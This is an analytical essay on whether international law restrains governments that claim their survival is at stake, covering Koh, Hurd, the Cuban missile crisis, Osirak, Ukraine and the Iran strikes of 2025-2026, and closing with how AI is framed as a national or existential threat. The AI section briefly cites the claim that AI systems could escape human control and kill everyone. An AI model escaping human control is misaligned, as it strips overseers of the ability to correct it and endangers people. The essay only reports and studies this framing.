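Harold Koh, an American law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, described in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) how states come to follow international rules by habit. The process starts with interaction, when someone challenges a government's conduct, perhaps by suing it or protesting through diplomats. This forces an interpretation, an argument about what the rule requires in that case. If the argument succeeds, the interpretation becomes part of the state's own statutes, court decisions and official routines, a step Koh calls internalization. A pilot trained on a manual that contains the rule then obeys it as part of the job, without asking what the country gains.

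Every step takes time, and the first two also require another party. An emergency can remove both the time and the other party. When a few people plan a strike in secret, only the government's own lawyers interpret the law, and nobody argues the other side. Rules that a state has already internalized are harder to undo. Pilots still have the manual, and senior officers still want a legal assurance, as Admiral Boyce did in 2003. A state therefore enters a crisis with the habits it formed in calmer years and has little chance to form new ones.

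As part of the threat claim, the government often says that time is short by naming a point of no return, such as the month when the rival will move its equipment underground. Sometimes that deadline is real. But anyone asking whether legal procedure could have worked should check the deadline as carefully as the danger, because a government can justify haste more easily than a refusal to consult.

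Even when lawyers are present and have time, they may disagree. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. When American aircraft were bombing Libya in 2011, the Pentagon's top lawyer and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the statute applied. Koh, by then at the State Department, argued that the operation was too limited to count as hostilities, and President Obama accepted his argument. Nobody had claimed that America's survival was at stake. Internalized law led the president to look for a legal argument but did not determine which one he would accept, and a frightened president has more reason to prefer the permissive one.

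Koh did not claim that his theory replaced the others. He wrote that interest-based explanations work best in areas such as trade and arms control, where states remain the main players. The use of force seems to belong with arms control, which suggests he would not have expected internalized procedure alone to stop a determined government.

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, in *How to Influence States* (2004), described how states can be influenced without penalties or good arguments. In what they called acculturation, states, or the people who run them, copy the beliefs and behaviour of the group they identify with because they feel pressure to conform. In the decades after the Second World War, for example, countries with hardly any scientists set up national science agencies because UNESCO had taught governments that a modern state has one. A government might likewise comply with the ban on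 force because respectable states do not bomb their neighbours.

The effect of this pressure depends on which states the government cares about. In a crisis, it may give less weight to the General Assembly and more to two or three allies who share its fear. If those allies would admire an attack, the pressure to conform pushes the government toward war. Their strong disapproval, however, may count for more than a vote by a hundred distant states. Goodman and Jinks also accept that acculturated states often adopt the form of a practice without much of its substance. A government that obeyed mainly to look respectable could therefore attack first and treat a well-drafted letter to the Security Council afterwards as sufficient.

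### The ban on war as permission

All these theories treat the law as a restraint on governments, but Hurd (2016), in *The permissive power of the ban on war*, argues that the Charter also helps them to fight. In earlier centuries a ruler might give an unpaid debt or a dynastic quarrel as the reason for a war. The Charter ruled out such reasons and left self-defence as the only one a state can lawfully give when it acts without the Council. Hurd thinks this makes a war for national security easier to choose, because a government that can describe its war as defensive now has the authority of the law behind it.

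He adds that powerful states have widened the permission since 1945 without amending the text. The American delegation meant to rule out force before an armed attack, and one of its members, Harold Stassen, said so at the time. Governments and scholars nevertheless came to accept anticipatory self-defence in principle. Self-defence also came to cover force used after an attack was over, as when the United States invoked it to bomb Libya in April 1986, ten days after the bombing of a Berlin disco. States have used the same argument to justify rescuing citizens abroad, keeping friendly governments in power and killing suspected terrorists with drones. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher* goes further and argues that the erosion of these limits has given the American military a legal foundation for "forever war".

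If Hurd is right, a government that claims its survival is at stake is acting within the law, because the law permits war on exactly that ground. Machiavelli wrote that a necessary war is just, and Hurd updates this to "that war is legal which is necessary". He calls the ban on war infrangible, meaning that states cannot break it as long as they fight for their own security. On this account, an accepted survival claim can turn a possible violation into compliance, so counting violations would be a poor way to tell whether the law restrains states.

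"Infrangible" is too strong. Hurd himself notes that many people condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal, and the condemnation would make no sense if a state's own view of its security settled the matter. He also says that critics can defeat a claim of self-defence by showing that the country's security did not require the war. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, holding that the requirement of necessity is strict and objective and leaves a state no discretion. Hurd shows that powerful states can often get their reading of the rule accepted, which is a serious problem for the law but does not make the rule impossible to break.

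Hurd's claim about behaviour also needs more evidence than he gives. He shows that governments plead self-defence almost every time they use force, and that they no longer officially cite honour, profit or colonial conquest. This could mean that the law has made defensive wars easier to start, or equally that governments start the same wars as before and describe them differently. Hurd says that the change in justifications does not by itself show how often states fight. To show that the legal permission for self-defence causes wars, a researcher would need cases in which a government hesitated until its lawyers found a defensive argument.

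Hurd accepts that the need for justification is also a restraint. Governments want their wars to look lawful, so they find it harder to do things they have no plausible legal argument for, most clearly wars of conquest. Giving a reason has other consequences that Hurd doesn't discuss. A government that says an attack is imminent has made a claim that journalists, inspectors and foreign intelligence services can check. The reason also limits what the government can do next. If it says it must destroy a laboratory to survive, it will have trouble explaining why it is bombing the ports a month later.

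This restraint works least well against a survival claim based on secret evidence, because nobody can check the evidence until the strike is over. It also does nothing to stop a government that sincerely believes its claim and interprets the law permissively. It does work against a leader who wants a larger war than the danger justifies, because the leader must make a new argument for each new target, and an ally or a general can refuse each time.

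An accepted survival claim thus affects each reason for complying differently:

| Reason to comply | Effect of an accepted survival claim | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Smaller loss among states that accept the claim, larger among those that suspect a pretext | Most of its value, unless destruction is nearly certain |
| Reciprocity | Little, as it is already weak in treaties with many members | Direct bargains with the rival |
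| Retaliation | Other states have an excuse to stay out | The victim's own response |
| Precedent | A higher cost, because acceptance strengthens the precedent | Fear that a rival will use the same argument |
| Outcasting | Fewer states join in, and the attacker cares less | Loss of arms, intelligence and credit |
| Management | Little, since the breach is deliberate | Inspections that can disprove the claim |
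| Legitimacy | The nation's right to survive competes with right process | Other states' demand for equal treatment |
| Internalized procedure | Secrecy and haste cut the argument short | Statutes, manuals and officers who want a legal opinion |
| Acculturation | The government listens more to allies who share its fear | Those allies' disapproval, if they disapprove |
| Need for justification | A ready argument for self-defence | Reasons that others can check, and limits on later targets |

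## What states did when they said their survival was at stake

Governments that say their survival is at stake usually add a legal argument. The United States did so over Cuba in 1962, Israel over an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Russia over Ukraine in 2022, and Israel and the United States over Iran in 2025 and 2026. These cases offer some evidence about which reasons for obeying the law still matter to governments after they make such a claim. The evidence is limited because the lawful course was often also the one a government would choose out of fear of the other side's weapons.

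### A blockade by another name

In the summer of 1962 some members of Congress claimed, as yet without evidence, that the Soviet Union was turning Cuba into a nuclear missile base. Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked what the law would allow if they were right. Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on 30 August in *Authority Under International Law to Take Action*. He concluded that the United States could use "relatively extreme measures", including force, to end or prevent such a threat. But it first had to turn to the collective security organizations it belonged to, if there was time, and it could use no more force than necessary.

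Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, was more doubtful. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman, 2019) describes his advice from that September. A wartime blockade was a problem because the United States was not at war with Cuba, and a peacetime one had to be proportionate to a specific wrong Cuba had committed. The Organization of American States (OAS) could endorse a blockade by a two-thirds vote. But under the UN Charter, regional bodies like the OAS can enforce the peace only with the Security Council's authorization, which the Soviet Union could veto.

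In October 1962 American spy planes photographed missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers debated whether to bomb the sites or stop ships bound for the island. Some wanted a declaration of war, which would have given the Navy a clear right to search other countries' vessels. Kennedy refused, partly because he expected a declaration to build pressure for an attack. Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State, thought self-defence was enough to justify any military action.

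On 22 October Kennedy announced a "quarantine" of offensive weapons bound for Cuba. Officials chose the word because "blockade" implied a state of war. The OAS voted for the measure the next day, before the Navy began stopping ships, and the State Department argued that a regional body could authorize it without the Security Council. The Navy detained and inspected only one vessel, the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered ship under Soviet charter. By 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

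The official legal case left out self-defence, although Kennedy's speech had described the missiles as weapons "of sudden mass destruction". Chayes later explained that a self-defence argument would have implied that each nation could decide such matters for itself. The argument would also have been weak. Lord Dilhorne, Britain's Lord Chancellor, summarized his government's legal advice that the blockade seemed designed to prevent the threat from becoming imminent, which makes it preventive force. Kennedy was also concerned about more than physical danger, saying privately that the missiles would embarrass him in the November elections.

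Regional approval may not have restrained Kennedy much. He told congressional leaders that if the OAS refused, he would go ahead with an illegal blockade. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Colman cites, thinks Washington won the vote with some "deft coercion" involving economic aid. Still, the need for a defensible case affected how the measure was designed. The Navy was to stop weapons but let food through, and to turn ships back instead of seizing them.

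Allied governments supported Kennedy but were not convinced by his lawyers' arguments. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked him for the best legal case he could make, then told his Canadian counterpart that legal criticisms were "sterile and irrelevant". Australian officials saw that if missiles in Cuba justified a blockade, the Soviet Union might one day "quarantine" American weapons on Australian soil. Richard Pedersen, an American diplomat at the UN, admitted in an internal paper that the missiles in Cuba and in Turkey were equally legal. Franck's theory would predict such demands for equal treatment, but Australia still decided that its alliance mattered more.

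### Acheson and his critics

In 1963 Acheson told a meeting of international lawyers that the propriety of the quarantine was not a legal issue. In the passage Just Security quotes, he reasoned that no law can destroy the state that creates it. This argument works better for domestic law, which a state creates by itself, than for the UN Charter, which states created together and which bans force partly to stop one state from destroying another.

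Other American lawyers thought the quarantine had been lawful self-defence. MacChesney (1963) accepted that threatened states will act whatever lawyers tell them. If the law denied them self-defence, he argued, their responses would be "either outside or above the law", which would surely be worse. McDougal (1963), in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, thought the episode proved that free peoples need not choose between legal restraint and survival. Both men defined self-defence broadly enough to cover the quarantine, but a Soviet lawyer could have used the same definition to justify a strike on the missiles in Turkey.

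Chayes gave a fuller answer in his 1974 book *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He thought law had played a substantial part in Kennedy's choice of a blockade over other actions, his appeal to the OAS and his approach to the UN, though he did not claim that it dictated them. A sceptic can reply that Kennedy made these choices for political reasons and lawyers then described them in legal terms. Chayes's change of position also complicates his account, because he had doubted that a blockade would be lawful before he became its chief legal advocate.

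Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during the crisis, replied to Acheson in a 1975 speech. In *Reflections on War and Peace*, he proposed putting another sentence beside Acheson's: "In a nuclear world, the survival of nations may depend upon law." He thought legal arguments had helped unite the OAS and NATO quickly behind the United States. He also feared that leaders were most likely to start a nuclear war if they felt cornered, so Kennedy had used the available time to look for a peaceful way out.

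Rusk then conceded that he could not flatly deny Acheson might have been right, because the Americans never saw a warhead on a missile on a launcher and nobody could say what Kennedy would have decided if they had. His concession fits the old *Caroline* test quite well. The test forbids an attack while there is still time to deliberate, and Kennedy held back during that time. Rusk would not vouch for what Kennedy would have done once it had run out.

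### The officer on the submarine

One story from the Cuban missile crisis would, if true, be strong evidence for the power of law. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Leys writes in a 2020 law journal article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, that an officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to a launch. On this account, Arkhipov believed that the Americans were not attacking and that a strike would therefore not be justified as self-defence.

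Arkhipov made no such argument in his only known public account, a 1997 talk. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that published the talk in English, notes that he avoided discussing nuclear weapons and left out his own role. He described aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres above the surfaced submarine, searchlights, and gunfire that blinded and shocked the captain, Valentin Savitsky. He said it became clear after a couple of minutes that the aircraft was firing past the boat, not at it.

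Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not aboard, gave more detail in 2012. In his version, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down.

Vadim Orlov, who was on board, said the crisis happened before the submarine surfaced. In his recollection, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans, then controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other officers and found all three agreed that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was under water, then changed his mind. Accounts of the crisis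 therefore conflict about where the submarine was and how close it came to firing.

None of these accounts describes Arkhipov reasoning about the law. Leys seems to have turned a factual judgement that nobody was attacking into a legal one. The fact would have mattered just as much to an officer who knew nothing about the law of self-defence but did not want to start a nuclear war. Arkhipov himself suggested that if Savitsky had dived at once, nobody on board would have stopped to ask whether the plane was shooting at them or around them.

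### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel had tried to persuade France to abandon the project. International inspectors had access to the site, but Menachem Begin's government did not trust them to catch Iraq making a bomb. According to Just Security, it told the Security Council that it had "performed an elementary act of self-preservation" and exercised its right of self-defence. The first phrase sounds like the self-preservation claim, but self-defence is a right under the UN Charter, so Begin's government evidently didn't want to rely on survival alone.

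The Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, with the United States voting in favour, so Israel's survival claim failed legally. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and the United States only delayed some deliveries of fighter aircraft for a few weeks. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could not retaliate forcefully. Israel therefore faced few consequences, as Guzman's theory would predict when neither retaliation nor reputation has much force.

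Whether the raid made Israel safer is still disputed. Iraq later pursued a bomb in secret, and inspectors uncovered a large enrichment programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Some historians think the attack drove Saddam Hussein to commit far more money and people to the effort. If they are right, the strike delayed Iraq's programme but made the later danger worse.

### Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops entered Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin said that NATO's expansion toward Russia threatened his country's existence. Ukraine was not a member of NATO and had no date for joining, so Just Security treats this as a claim of preventive self-defence. Putin's formal argument relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter and on treaties with two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine, which Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. Russia's upper house, the audience whose consent the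 law required, had already approved the use of troops abroad with no votes against, though its members had little freedom to refuse.

Few other governments accepted the claim. After Russia vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, on 2 March 2022 to deplore the aggression and demand a withdrawal. In October 143 states rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions, with the same numbers against and abstaining. A resolution supporting Ukraine in February 2025 drew only 93 votes, with 18 against and 65 abstentions. The United States, under a new president who wanted a quick settlement, voted against it. The texts differed, so the fall in support doesn't mean that dozens of governments had come to believe Putin's account of the danger.

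Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut off much of its trade. Outcasting on this very large scale did not end the war, which Russia's government had told its people was a fight for the country's existence. But Russia has not bombed the NATO countries that send Ukraine weapons or used a nuclear weapon. The likely response of the United States and its allies explains that restraint better than the UN Charter does, since Russia had already broken the Charter.

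Ukraine's existence really was under attack, and it did not need a special doctrine to justify defending itself. Russian troops had crossed its border, so Article 51 of the UN Charter plainly allowed it to fight back and other states to help.

### Two attacks on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. In its published legal case, quoted in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, Israel described an "imminent and existential threat" from an Iranian nuclear weapons programme. It also argued that Iran was already taking part in an armed conflict with Israel through the groups it backed, including Hamas and Hezbollah. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right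 to defend itself, but most of the international lawyers who commented were critical.

President Donald Trump then announced that the nuclear programme had been "completely and totally obliterated". That claim became harder to defend on 28 February 2026, when the two countries attacked again. Khachatryan (2026) reports in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that they carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military command.

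Israel maintained that the 2025 conflict had never ended. American officials gave several reasons for attacking Iran, which the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen set out in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this. The White House report sent to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

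The United States sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter within days, and Iran invoked the same article for its reply. Khachatryan thinks Iran was right at first, because Article 51 allows force against an aggressor. But Iranian drones then hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai, and no reading of self-defence covers attacks on countries that had not attacked Iran.

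Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the American and Israeli operation within hours, though Canada's prime minister later called it inconsistent with international law. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand declined to judge its legality but shared its aims. Belgium's foreign minister said it broke the rules but was justified for the sake of global security. Spain, Italy and France rejected its legality, although the French president also blamed Iran and spoke of its "existential threats to global security". China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Many of these statements were too hedged to count as support or opposition, so the most reliable figures come from the Security Council.

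On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan, and did not mention the strikes of 28 February. The Council had condemned Israel for the Osirak strike in 1981, but this difference is poor evidence that the law has changed. The United States was willing to allow the 1981 condemnation, whereas it had taken part in the 2026 strikes and could veto any text condemning them.

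Britain's response comes closest to an example of law limiting what a state did. Britain first refused to support the American attack, citing international law. After a strike on its base in Cyprus, it let American forces use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against the missile sites that Iran was using to attack its neighbours. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's most senior lawyer, argues in a Just Security article on Operation Epic Fury that this distinction is artificial, since Britain would be in the same armed conflict either way. Even if he is right about the legal effect, the United States had to do without the bases for a time, and Britain then limited the targets, at least nominally.

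The war also expanded beyond the reasons both sides had given for it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, laid mines, and during a ceasefire in April reportedly charged ships millions of dollars to pass. The United States blockaded Iran's ports on 13 April, hours after peace talks collapsed, and kept the blockade to use in negotiations. Khachatryan objects that self-defence permits what is necessary to halt an attack, not what improves a negotiating position. In mid-June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Within three weeks Iran had attacked three tankers and American aircraft were bombing Iran again. Each government found a new reason to expand the war when it needed one, although having to give reasons is supposed to make expansion harder.

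In early December 2026 the talks remained stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that the blockade continued. Iran still claimed control of the strait. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quoted Trump saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Iran's government, which Israel had called an existential threat, was now also making a survival claim. Its spokesman said the blockade would make the country more determined to defend its "very existence".

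### The quarrel over self-preservation

Shany and Cohen wrote their article because they saw that lawyers broadly agreed the February attack was illegal, while many governments did not seem to mind. They considered two explanations besides the simple one that international law no longer matters.

One explanation was that governments thought the attack on Iran "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that dates from 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorization to stop atrocities in Kosovo. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had lost much of its remaining standing. Its threats to strike its neighbours, which it soon carried out, damaged that standing further.

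The other was that the right of self-preservation was coming back. In the nineteenth century, lawyers used it to excuse preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. Most lawyers now think the Charter replaced it, but Shany and Cohen suspect it survived implicitly, for instance in the International Court of Justice's hesitation to rule out all use of nuclear weapons in 1996. They argue that Israel faced a state openly committed to its destruction, a Security Council that would not act, and a law of self-defence under which it had to wait until a possibly mortal attack was imminent. They call both developments "highly problematic" because any government could abuse them, and they want international institutions to deal with such threats before they become existential.

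Their argument explains why Israel might reject the law better than it explains why Israel needed to do so in February 2026. They point out that the strikes of 2025 had set the nuclear programme back, which made the danger less urgent. In 2025 they had been willing to see Israel's attack as part of a continuing war, but they found that much harder to argue after the ceasefires that followed.

Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) that the attackers had not asked for a vote in the Security Council and would not have won nine votes there even without a veto. The attackers had not gone to the General Assembly or any regional body either. Kennedy had taken more care over procedure by appealing to the OAS, even if he did so hurriedly. Other means of pressure were also available, and the United States had abandoned one of them when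 it left an earlier agreement limiting Iran's nuclear work.

Dannenbaum and Hamilton's best argument is about equal treatment. A state can break a rule to change it, but it must then offer a new rule that every state may use. Neither Israel nor the United States proposed one, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that any country may attack whoever threatens it. Dannenbaum and Hamilton are less convincing when they explain the silence of American allies by fear of Trump or by hope that the war would turn out well. That is plausible, but they can't know foreign ministries' motives any better than Shany and Cohen can.

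Just Security's article on self-preservation accepts that Israel may regard Iran as an existential threat, but calls it a misuse of language to turn that fear into a legal argument, and notes that Putin's argument in 2022 was much the same. Small states have tended to treat their own vulnerability as a reason to uphold international law. In 1973 Kenya told the Security Council that nothing endangers a small nation's self-preservation more than the belief that it can dispense with international law, even temporarily. More recently, several states, either island nations threatened by rising seas or their supporters, cited a right to survival before the International Court of Justice to argue for stronger legal duties on everyone. The court answered the questions before it without relying on that right.

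Watkin offers the fullest defence of the strikes. He argues that a ceasefire only pauses a war, and that the United States, Israel, Iran and Iran's allied groups had been fighting on and off since at least 2019. On that view, lawyers should ask whether the renewed force was necessary and proportionate to the whole danger, not whether an attack was imminent in February 2026. Even he has doubts about the American case. He asks what had changed since Trump declared the programme obliterated, and why American security required regime change or unconditional surrender. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, was open to treating Israel's 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence but saw no similar justification in 2026.

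Watkin's view is a problem because either side can use it. If a ceasefire leaves the right to attack intact, Iran could also have struck first in February. Khachatryan holds that a ceasefire ends the armed attack under Article 51, so a state must suffer a new attack before it can use force again. That rule is harsh on a country watching its enemy rearm, but without it a ceasefire would be worth little.

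Hardly any government has claimed a legal right of self-preservation in terms that its rivals could also use, so on the evidence so far, no new right of that kind is emerging. But some governments have become more willing to overlook a breach of the ban on force when they dislike the victim or need the attacker. Khachatryan thinks the ban could lapse this way without anyone repealing it, as states keep using the word "self-defence" for whatever they believe their grievances entitle them to do.

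### Law or fear

| Case | What was in danger, according to the claim | Who accepted it | Legal argument | Course not taken | Response abroad | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | The United States and its hemisphere | Congress, the OAS, most allies | Regional authorization | Air strike, invasion | Support, with private legal doubts | Force limited to stopping ships |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | The Israeli cabinet | Self-defence | Reliance on inspections | Unanimous condemnation, few penalties | Force limited to one raid |
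| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | Russia's parliament, a few allies | Self-defence | Negotiated limits on NATO | 141 votes to 5 against Russia, heavy sanctions | No attack on NATO, no nuclear use |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel | The United States, other G7 leaders | Self-defence, continuing conflict | Further negotiation | Divided | A ceasefire after twelve days |
| Iran, 2026 | Israel, world security | Some Western governments | Self-defence, continuing conflict | A vote at the UN | Divided, no condemnation by the Council | Britain's limits on its bases, for a time |

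The table includes only cases in which somebody said that survival was at stake and then used force, so it can't show how often such claims lead to war. Measuring that would also require cases in which governments felt the same fear and held back. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and North Korea's main reactor in 1994, but decided against it both times. In 1994, the prospect of a war that could devastate Seoul seems to have mattered far more to them than Article 2(4).

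The attackers seem to have been most careful toward opponents who could do them terrible damage, the Soviet Union in 1962 and NATO after 2022, and least careful toward Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2026, which could do much less. The ban on force protected all of these states equally, so it can't explain the difference. The public arguments also don't show why each government acted, since a leader driven by fear, ambition or concern about an election would probably have given the same legal reasons.

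Law affected how governments acted more clearly than whether they acted. It gave Kennedy a reason to take the quarantine to the OAS and Britain a reason to withhold its bases. A better test of whether law restrains a frightened government would be a case in which the government had little reason to fear retaliation but obeyed the law anyway. Israel had little reason to fear retaliation from Iraq, and it attacked the Osirak reactor. Britain obeyed the law for a while in 2026, but nobody had said that its survival was at stake.

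## How AI is described as a threat to a nation or to humanity

People who call AI an existential threat can mean different things. An American senator may mean that China will build the most powerful systems first and use them to dominate the United States. A computer scientist may mean that AI systems, whoever builds them, could escape human control and kill everyone. The referent object is a nation in the senator's claim and the human species in the scientist's.

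These claims call for different measures. If China's lead is the danger, the response is to build faster, keep advanced chips out of China and, at the extreme, sabotage its data centres. If AI itself is the danger, everyone has to slow down, which requires China's cooperation. A government that believes both claims can't easily ask China to join a slowdown while trying to cut off its chip supply.

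### Threats larger than a state

*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extends securitization theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object (the thing said to be threatened) is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. The usual example is the Cold War, when leaders on each side said a whole way of life was in danger and presented local wars from Korea to Angola as part of that threat.

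The Copenhagen School argued that most securitization would happen among states and similar groups, because they can easily present one another as threats. Someone who speaks for all humanity has more trouble finding an audience, because humanity has no parliament and usually no outside enemy to unite it. Rivals can still unite against a shared danger if they agree on what it is, but the Cold War divided humanity because each side named the other as the danger.

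The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He compared attempts since the 1940s to bring about such action, including campaigns over the ozone hole, nuclear winter and the loss of biodiversity. He studied three in depth: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He counted an attempt as failed if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue presented it as an existential threat to humanity and proposed a way to avert it, but states did too little to reduce the danger.

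Sears argues that the great powers decide the outcome because no world government can act for humanity. Within each power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. The result depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each camp has at home, and what leaders believe about the danger. If leaders fear their rival more than the shared danger, they put national power first.

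The failure to control the atomic bomb is his clearest case. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch's plan, which drew on a report Dean Acheson had helped produce, would have put uranium mines and all dangerous atomic work under an international authority with inspectors. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

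This fits Sears's theory, since each government seems to have feared the other more than the weapon. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that left the Americans with a monopoly for years, however they described the danger. The case therefore doesn't show the effect of the words separately from the effect of the weapons, nor does it explain why the failure lasted. In *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones suggests that states came to find the routine of nuclear deterrence reassuring, even though it could end in mutual extermination.

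Sears's definition of failure is also awkward because it builds in a bad outcome, even though a government that thinks only of its own nation can still make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty. They think the same could happen with AI. If Washington made companies protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained system, to stop China from copying them, this would also keep the weights from terrorists. The biological example is less encouraging than it looks, because the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

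### Who speaks for humanity

In a 2020 article, Sears proposed "existential security", a policy that would make the survival of humankind the first aim of security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, replied that the proposal was itself a securitizing move. Somebody would have to decide who counts as humanity, what endangers it and what people must give up to protect it. They worry that a global security elite would make those decisions within the existing hierarchy of states, and they ask whether powerful countries might pass off their own interests as everyone's. They note that states have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilization.

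The United States and a few allies could declare, in the name of humanity, that no other country may train the most powerful AI systems, while continuing to train their own. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already divides the world in a similar way, since it recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons.

Hobson and Corry also object that Sears treats risks as threats. Unlike a direct and looming threat, a risk may be distant and uncertain, so an emergency declared against it might never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which a civilization might need pervasive surveillance to stop someone from using a catastrophic technology.

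Their objection is a good reason to ask who would enforce a global rule and whether the rule would bind the enforcer. It is a weaker reason to prefer national security, since strong states also extend their power in its name. The objection has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

### What the texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how Americans talk about AI and security. They wanted to separate threat logic, which treats a danger as an enemy to defeat by exceptional means, from risk logic, which treats it as a hazard to manage by precaution and regulation. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, by scientists and technical organizations, and by journalists at CNN and *The New York Times*. They then marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation".

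The study found both logics in the government's texts. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up nearly 11 percent and "regulation" about 3 percent. That report referred to China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

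Part of this contrast reflects what each body had been asked to do, since a commission on national security was almost bound to write about armies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make this point too. They also considered whether the difference came from the presidents, with more threat logic under Trump and more risk logic under Biden, but they had too few texts to tell.

Most of the scientists and technical experts took humanity as the referent object. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes Chinese and Western scientists, warned of catastrophe but called for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified its statements as risk logic. They classified the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat logic because it placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.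 That second classification seems wrong, or at least too hasty, because the sentence contains no enemy, deadline or particular measure, and so lacks most of the plot that a securitizing move needs.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, January 2026) compares laws, executive orders and strategy papers on AI that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. Guo and Zhang used a program to find terms that appeared together within a 15-word span more often than chance would predict, scoring terms that always appear together as 1. They then mapped the links and looked for the terms with the most connections.

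| Texts | Most connected term | Term most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Approximate mentions of that term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health | 0.52 | 65 |
| United States | Risk | Robustness | 0.38 | 1 |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability | 0.24 | 9 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The European Union treats AI as a product to be certified, the United States as a system to be made reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it explains failures of international coordination better than rivalry does.

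The last column of the table shows a problem with this evidence. Each mention of a word stays inside a moving 15-word window for 15 steps, so dividing the number of windows containing the word by 15 gives a rough count of its mentions. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the American texts, and so does "reliability", the next closest term. The finding that Americans think of safety as an engineering property therefore seems to depend on one mention of each word. The European result is much firmer, and the Chinese result falls between the two.

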